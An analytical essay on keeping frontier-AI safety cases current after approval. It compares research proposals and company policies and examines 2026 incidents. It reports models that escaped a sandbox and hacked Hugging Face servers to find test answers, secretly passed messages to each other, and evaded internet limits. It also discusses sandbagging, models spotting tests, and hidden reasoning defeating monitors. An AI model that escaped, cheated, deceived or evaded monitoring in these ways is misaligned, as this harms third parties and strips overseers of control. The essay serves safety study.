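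| Buhl and colleagues | A set date, or an event such as a new way round the safeguards | Measures tied to claims, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests | Senior managers or a regulator, after a separate review | The developer revises the case or writes a new one |
| Goemans and colleagues | A change in context, such as a new kind of cyberattack | The model, what people do with it, and cyber threats in general | The developer, under a written protocol | The developer can take the model offline |

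Approval expires at the end of the period in the first row, which Clymer and his co-authors call the "deployment window". They give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a window. At that level, the total chance would be about 1 per cent over ten one-year windows, but about 1.2 per cent in a single year if each window lasted a month. A regulator would therefore do better to set an annual limit, so that a developer could not make a system look safer by asking for a shorter window.

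Buhl and her co-authors give the clearest trigger for a new safety case. In their example, the developer allows for some additional training and a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Once improvements exceed these buffers, the developer must write a new safety case. The training buffer covers additional training that uses "over 10%" of the computing power used in pre-training. This figure has no upper limit, so no one can tell when a developer has exceeded the buffer.

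Their other triggers require more judgement. If users find a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, the developer has to decide whether it is serious enough to reopen the argument. Companies' own rules can be even less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and notes that the developer could say more about what would make an update necessary.

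### A capability claim in the four-step loop

Under the 2015 proposal for dynamic safety cases, engineers would identify doubts, monitor them, analyse the data and respond. The claim that a model lacks a particular dangerous capability can show how well this process suits frontier AI. In the template by Goemans et al., the example claim is that the model cannot raise a technically minded amateur to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. This claim is about the model without safeguards, so a high refusal rate does not support it.

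The developer cannot safely test this on a power station, so it uses proxy tasks such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. Evaluators first need to know how well amateurs and apprentices do without the model. They can then measure how well amateurs do with it, or let the model attempt the tasks itself.

The first step of the loop fits this argument well. Goemans and colleagues attach "defeaters" to their claims, which are ways the evidence could fail to support them. Defeaters are close to the assurance deficits of the 2015 proposal, and some of the defeaters appear in the table as things to measure.

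| Doubt about the claim | What the developer could monitor | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffolding makes the model more capable | Public rankings of AI agents, and new test scores with the best known tools | Improvements that their inventors keep secret |
| Extra training brings out more ability | Test scores after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations | Better training data, such as a state's private list of vulnerabilities |
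| The model deliberately underperforms in tests | Scores after fine-tuning, and sudden jumps between models in the same family | Abilities that fine-tuning fails to bring out |
| Somebody invents a new kind of attack | Shared reports on cyber threats | An attack that does its damage before anyone reports it |

The developer can measure something relevant to each doubt, but attackers have reason to hide the evidence the developer needs. This problem does not arise when checking a mechanical part, such as a brake, for wear.

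### Capability that grows after release

Suppose that amateurs solve 20 per cent of the tasks alone and apprentices solve 50 per cent. With the new model, amateurs solve 35 per cent, which is 15 points below the apprentices. A third party then publishes better scaffolding, and amateurs who use it solve 42 per cent. The margin has shrunk by almost half, to 8 points, although the developer has not changed the model.

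If the developer expected scores to rise by 15 points a year, it would expect the margin to last one year. If they actually rose by 30 points a year, the claim would be false after six months, and a developer that waited for the agreed date would find out six months late. The date is useful as a deadline, but the developer also needs to repeat the tests whenever the tools improve.

Experiments with human volunteers are too slow and expensive to repeat every week. Automated tests are cheaper, so the developer could run them often and run a new human experiment when the score rises. However, an automated test measures what the model can do by itself or with a little help, whereas the claim is about what an amateur can do with the model.

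Clymer and colleagues suggest including easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that scores zero on the hard tasks one month might still score zero the next, even if it has improved a lot. Success on the easier versions is a leading indicator that gives the developer some warning.

### Tests that differ from real use

A model's low test score supports a safety claim only if the tests resemble real attacks and are carried out with as much effort and skill as attackers would use. Exercises in which the model must find a hidden string are easy to mark, but a real network has no such string by which an attacker would know when to stop. Volunteers in an experiment may also be less determined than criminals. Goemans and his co-authors add that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on.

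Users can put in far more effort than testers. If 50 testers spend 100 hours each on a model, they put in 5,000 hours. If 10 million people then use it every week, and one in 1,000 spends an hour trying to make it better at hacking, those users will put in 10,000 hours in the first week. Most of them will be less skilled than the testers, but they can share what they find.

This matters for the third step of the loop, which turns data into confidence. Suppose the developer starts out 90 per cent confident that the model lacks the capability, and thinks the tests would have a 60 per cent chance of revealing it if it were there. If the tests reveal nothing, confidence should rise to about 96 per cent. Running the same tests again a month later would raise it very little further, because a method that missed the capability once would probably miss it again. The developer would need a different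 method to learn much more.

Clymer and his co-authors point out that it is easy to show that a model has a dangerous capability, because one only has to get it to perform the tasks. A convincing demonstration should therefore immediately overturn a claim that the model lacks the capability, however many earlier tests found nothing. It would be a mistake to pool the demonstration with the earlier results, as the method for the taxiing aircraft does with barrier failures.

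Goemans and his co-authors treat the claims in their template as either true or false and do not offer a way to calculate confidence in them. They leave it to later research to attach probabilities and to work out how safety assessments should change as new evidence arrives. Their template for frontier AI therefore includes the doubts and the monitoring but leaves out most of the analysis.

### Harm too rare to count

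Operators of ordinary machines can sometimes judge safety by counting accidents, but this would take too long for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety target that limits the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people to less than one in 10 million per year. A developer relying only on the absence of such events would need about 30 million years of operation to be 95 per cent confident of meeting this target. Even a much looser target could not be confirmed this way, since a developer may replace a model within a year or two.

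Developers could count attempted misuse instead. Suppose one conversation in 10 million is a serious attempt to plan an attack, and monitoring software flags 99 per cent of these and 0.1 per cent of innocent conversations. Out of 100 million conversations, it would flag about 10 serious attempts and 100,000 innocent ones. Reviewers would have to check about 10,000 flags for each serious attempt they found.

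Even then they would have learned only that somebody tried. They may not be able to tell from the conversation whether the model made the attacker more capable. A student asking for help with a hacking exercise could get a better answer than a criminal does. If an attack succeeds, investigators may never find out that the attacker used a model, or which one.

Flagged conversations are still worth reading, because a reviewer may see a user get the model to do something that the tests suggested it could not do. That would be evidence against the claim even if no harm followed. However, a developer usually cannot see these conversations if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to run.

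### When the claim fails

Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer prepare two documents before release. A revision protocol sets out how to update the safety case when the context changes, and an emergency protocol sets out how to take the model offline quickly if there is evidence that the case is failing.

They also give reasons why this might not work. An attack could cause harm before monitoring detects it. A developer may hesitate to withdraw a model because it would lose money by doing so. Developers also cannot recall weights that other people have copied, so they have to look further ahead from the start when writing a safety case for an open model.

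A less drastic response would be to change the argument. If the model turns out to have the capability, the developer could switch from inability to control and argue that safeguards stop users from exploiting it. The trucks in the platoon similarly fall back to a weaker guarantee, but engineers have worked out and certified that fallback in advance. An AI developer would need to have the safeguards and the evidence for them ready before the inability claim failed. It would also need different monitoring, because the refusal rate was irrelevant to the inability claim but would be very important to the control claim. In 2024, Buhl and her co-authors thought there were no well-established methods for supporting arguments based on control, trustworthiness or deference. They also expected inability arguments to stop working once models crossed dangerous thresholds.

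The conflict of interest is a good reason to prefer the outside auditors that Clymer and his co-authors want, at least for the decision to withdraw a model. The developer will probably notice a problem first, but it should not be the only party able to act. An auditor would need access to the test results and usage data, and a withdrawal threshold agreed with the developer before release.

### The system around the model

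In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's capabilities are only part of what makes it dangerous. They observe that safety cases for frontier AI usually consider these capabilities in isolation from any particular use. The University of York group, which includes two of the researchers behind earlier work on through-life methods, considers capability assessments essential but wants them to be one part of a larger argument, which it calls balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG).

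The larger argument has four connected parts. One covers ethics, including trade-offs between safety and other values, such as fairness. Another covers the whole system in which the AI works, such as a vehicle or a hospital's procedures. The other two cover models trained for a single purpose and general-purpose models. To show why the parts must connect, the group uses the example of software that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. A doctor's concern about giving a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure becomes a penalty in the model's training, so the clinical and technical claims depend on each other.

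The main benefit for updating would be that engineers could trace a change from one part to another. If the developer of a general-purpose model weakened a safeguard, a hospital could look up which of its own claims relied on it. A change could also start outside the model. Habli and his co-authors argue that a model capable of helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat cannot produce this harm by itself, because the harm also requires a person with bad intentions and the necessary resources. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, a model that had been safe enough might no longer be, even though its test scores had not changed.

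*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* considers a related problem, which is that many organisations build products on a model that another company owns and can change without notice. The paper's case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. If the supplier changed the underlying model, the government's test results would describe a model it no longer used. A monitor could detect the change by comparing version numbers, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest for vehicles, but only if the supplier updates the number whenever it changes the model.

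The paper proposes three connected tools. A "builder" automatically updates the safety case after each round of design or testing and adds monitoring results. A government body or accredited third party uses a "validator" to check independently that the evidence is authentic and that the safety measures still work. A "registry" stores the approved versions so that oversight bodies can see what changed. People would still have to decide how a worse test score affects the safety claims that rely on it.

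### Whether AI safety cases kept the through-life part

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety researchers for using the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. In established industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of design until they retire the system. Feakins et al. say that AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release, and treat it as safe because its developer could not find a problem. They compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in tests, when it is safe because of a long series of careful engineering decisions.

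The criticism applies most strongly to the period before release. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions and only mention that developers could adapt the framework to training. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to cover earlier choices too, such as removing information about chemical and biological weapons from the training data. They also object to later work by Hilton and others that uses a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

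It is less convincing for the period after release. All three of the 2024 proposals call for monitoring and specify a response if the case stops holding. Feakins and his co-authors acknowledge that Buhl and her colleagues briefly discuss through-life steps. The proposals mostly lack the detail that would make updating routine, such as a threshold for each claim and a rule for tracing its failure to the claims it supports. Feakins and his co-authors' own example lacks this detail too. Their diagram includes claims that monitoring after release detects dangerous output, but gives the success rates only as "X%".

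One of the more technical objections from Feakins and colleagues matters for updating. In the cyber template, the claim that new kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk rests directly on three pieces of evidence: the monitoring, the revision protocol and the emergency protocol. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. Such an argument would depend on monitoring detecting an attack before it does serious harm, and on the developer then acting. Goemans and colleagues doubt both points and list their doubts as defeaters. Stating the two points as assumptions, as Rushby recommends, would make the doubts much harder for an assessor to overlook.

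Feakins and his co-authors also reject a suggestion by Clymer's group that regulators turn safety cases into "hard standards" where possible, arguing that standards are static and safety cases are dynamic. This seems too strict, since a fixed rule becomes a problem when nobody revisits the argument behind it. Clymer's group gives the example that a model is probably safe if it cannot replicate itself on the internet, or if its weights are secure and its developer monitors its actions well enough. That standard works much like a conditional safety certificate, and a developer could recheck it every week.

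### Whether safety cases are worth writing

Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases help at all. Ryan Greenblatt argues that they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm the way researchers think, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Leveson made a similar objection to safety cases in engineering. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should gather evidence about risk throughout development. This is good practice, but it does not show that people who have to argue for a model's safety will look equally hard for evidence against it. The temptation to overlook such evidence could be greater after release, when the developer has customers and has already told a regulator that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

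Clymer et al. propose to remedy this by having a third party write a "risk case" against the system, so that the regulator hears both sides, as a court would. Feakins et al. point out that risk cases were first proposed as a replacement for safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The ministry's decision is a reason for caution, but paying someone to argue the other side is still attractive. The third party could also keep looking for counter-evidence after release, when the developer has the least reason to look for it.

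Another criticism, by Bowen and others, is that a developer only has to confirm one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". They base this on British defence standards from 1997. Feakins and his co-authors call this reading questionable because military engineers keep reassessing equipment until it leaves service. The Ministry of Defence's 1997 software standard, 00-55, supports Feakins's group, because it covered later changes in deployment. But Bowen's group could fairly reply that many military safety cases went unused anyway, as Haddon-Cave found.

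Supporters are cautious too. AISI reported that researchers disagree widely about how likely severe risks are and how well particular safety methods work, and took this as a reason to publish sketches that others could criticise. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to start writing safety cases now because practice will improve the methods. They also advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, which may be harder for a company that has just paid for one for its new model.

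## What AI developers and regulators require after approval

AI developers have published policies for handling the risks of more capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the testing organisation METR, compares three early ones. All three developers planned to test models during training and before and after release, and to halt if their safeguards were inadequate. They also expected to update the policies as they learned more.

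A duty to update a document only requires someone to issue a new version on a certain date or after a certain event. Unlike a dynamic safety case, it does not tie any claim in the document to data.

### What the documents require

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, requires Risk Reports. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), uses "alert thresholds", which are test results suggesting that a model may be close to a dangerous capability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to report on their riskiest models.

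| Document | What triggers action | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A model reaches High or Critical capability | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release and, for Critical, during development too |
| Google DeepMind's policy | A model reaches an alert threshold | Have a company safety council or similar body review and approve a response plan |
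| Anthropic's policy | A Risk Report is due | Publish the report and seek outside review |
| EU code | Something materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks, or, for the most capable models, six months pass | Update the model's report |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the clearest triggers, but both companies' triggers depend on what the model can do. A capability threshold shows when a developer needs safeguards, but it doesn't show when an existing safeguard has stopped working. Google DeepMind's wording also leaves the response undecided until a model reaches the threshold.

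Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have independent experts review them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. A report could also go out of date as soon as somebody published an effective jailbreak.

Anthropic's change log gives some idea of what prompts revisions in practice. In April 2026 the company updated its safety roadmap because it had met two of its goals, and clarified two passages of its policy that readers had found unclear. Both reasons are sensible, but neither involved data from a model in use.

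The EU code comes closer to the first step of the 2015 proposal. Each model report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. An assessor could turn those conditions into a list of things to monitor. Serious incidents, further training and new tools can require an update, but someone must judge whether they "materially" undermine the explanation.

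Legal requirements also tend to begin when a model is released. Huijts points out in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, covers released models and only some risks from internal ones. According to Semafor's *View*, the US government has asked developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release and does not plan to publish the details. An assessment at that point would have been too late to prevent the most serious incident of 2026.

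### The Hugging Face incident

Evaluators often test dangerous abilities in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and assume that the model will stay inside it. This assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when models being tested for cyber abilities got out of the sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. OpenAI later found that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other, according to its technical report. The models had been leaving each other messages since May.

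At least two assumptions were therefore false, one about the sandbox and one about the effects of training. The messages fit Habli's view that accidents are rarely total surprises. If engineers had written down a claim that training did not encourage cheating and linked the messages to it, the messages could have served as a leading indicator for that claim.

OpenAI responded by pausing work that might repeat the failure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped any use of frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, for two weeks. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence about the model's behaviour.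 Many other tasks involving Astra, OpenAI's next model, stayed paused until their computing environments met a stricter security standard.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, a published policy, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI attributed the changes to both the breach and more capable models. It still described safety cases as a goal two months after the incident, so it probably had no complete safety case to revise. With one, engineers could have traced the sandbox's failure to every claim that relied on the sandbox.

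The new monitoring rules come much closer to a dynamic safety case. Software checks for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because staff must pause the activity if they are still uncertain.

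The requirements also change with new evidence about a model. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber abilities and then extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying records of the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the models broke into Hugging Face. But the engineers already knew about the incident when they expanded the monitoring, so the test was easier than an unfamiliar escape would be.

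A harder test came on 20 September, when a model in training got past its internet restrictions. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person responded three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. That was about five times the 30 minutes staff have to rule out a false alarm.

OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It also built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, so it doesn't rely on each research project to build its own shutdown mechanism. If people took as long to react as they did on 20 September, a model could still be out of control for almost 19 minutes, nearly all of it before anyone gave the command.

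### Safety cases before training continues

Both incidents happened before release, which is a strong reason to require a safety argument earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour appears at each level of capability.

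The proposal has three groups of technical safeguards: alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures. Because a list of safeguards doesn't make an argument by itself, the table adds hypothetical claims that each group could support and data that would count against them.

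| Safeguards | Possible claim | OpenAI's proposed measures | Data against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Training does not reward cheating | Check training tasks by hand and with AI agents; penalise models that exploit flaws in a task | Records of cheating that earned a high score |
| Containment | The model cannot get out of its sandbox | Have saved versions of the model attack the sandbox and nearby services | Any unauthorised outside connection |
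| Monitoring | Staff or software can stop a harmful action in time | Watch the model live, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically | A drill in which the pause fails or comes too late |

The September incident would have contradicted the second and third claims. Engineers could then have looked for other runs that used the same network settings or automatic stop.

OpenAI also recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds that block further progress. A falling rate of misbehaviour in tests could be a bad sign, because the model may have become better at recognising them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks when it thinks nobody is testing it, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40 per cent of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 6 per cent of them. If a later version recognises 90 per cent,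 the rate will fall to 1 per cent, even though the model behaves no better outside tests.

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they act, and monitors read this text for signs of trouble. To protect this monitoring, OpenAI advises developers not to show the text to automated graders during training. Otherwise, a model could learn to hide reasoning that lowers its score.

Monitors also pass concerns from one layer to the next. At OpenAI, one layer looks for patterns in the model's internal activity, a second reviews its reasoning and actions, and a third examines the full record and decides whether to involve a person. Each added layer reduces false alarms but can also miss a real problem. If each of three layers independently passes on 95 per cent of real problems, only about 86 per cent reach a person. A safety case should therefore include evidence for the whole chain.

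thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the main operational guidelines. Staff write down objections before a run starts, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve it. Developers must be able to pause a run and return to an earlier version of the model. After an incident, they look for the root cause and publish their findings.

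thezvi considers this far better than current practice, but doubts that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give the board and technical staff a veto too. He also wants an attempt to break the rules to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is an important addition, because a blocked attempt, like a brake failure that the backup covers, still weakens the claim about the first safeguard.

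The proposal covers only the reinforcement learning stage, whereas Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover the whole life cycle. If a training run rewarded some cheating and the developer relied on the sandbox to contain it, whoever approved the model for wider use would need to know this, because the model would no longer be in the sandbox.

### From proposal to practice

By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company also trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors most internal and external uses of them. Each review considers whether the combined safeguards are enough for the model's abilities and access, which addresses part of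 Feakins and colleagues' concern.

These reviews can stop a model's release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed the scope of its instructions. The check before release worked well here, but this does not show how OpenAI would handle a claim that failed after release.

A more informative example of learning from use comes from July 2026, when OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after it had caused incidents. Engineers turned the failures into new tests and changed the model and its monitoring before using it again. OpenAI reports that better scores on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. This resembles the outer loop for the taxiing aircraft, except that the data led to new tests instead of new probabilities.

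Outside assessors have begun to examine explicit claims. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to complement its safety cases, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess these claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
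- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A single confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim. But a record of no attempts is good evidence for it only if the fourth claim is true, since otherwise the monitors could have missed some. If an assessor found that models had become better at hiding their reasoning, engineers would have to reduce their confidence in the third claim too. This link between the claims would be hard to overlook if the safety case showed it.

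Apollo's team will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, so its findings will also need updating. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access that employees have, and thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of that.

Some critics think new procedures will not be enough. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and blamed a culture of rushing from one launch to the next, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. A safety case cannot fix that culture, and a rushed team could treat the case as another form to complete. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work that poses an "unacceptable safety risk", but keeping that promise depends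 on the judgement of the people under pressure.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common limits for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the plan, which would require a developer to show that it had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set capability level. For the first limit, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model does.

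The plan would measure capability by perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is easy to track during training, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The scaffolding that helped amateurs solve more hacking tasks in the earlier example would not change the model's perplexity. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The plan also does not specify who would enforce the limits.
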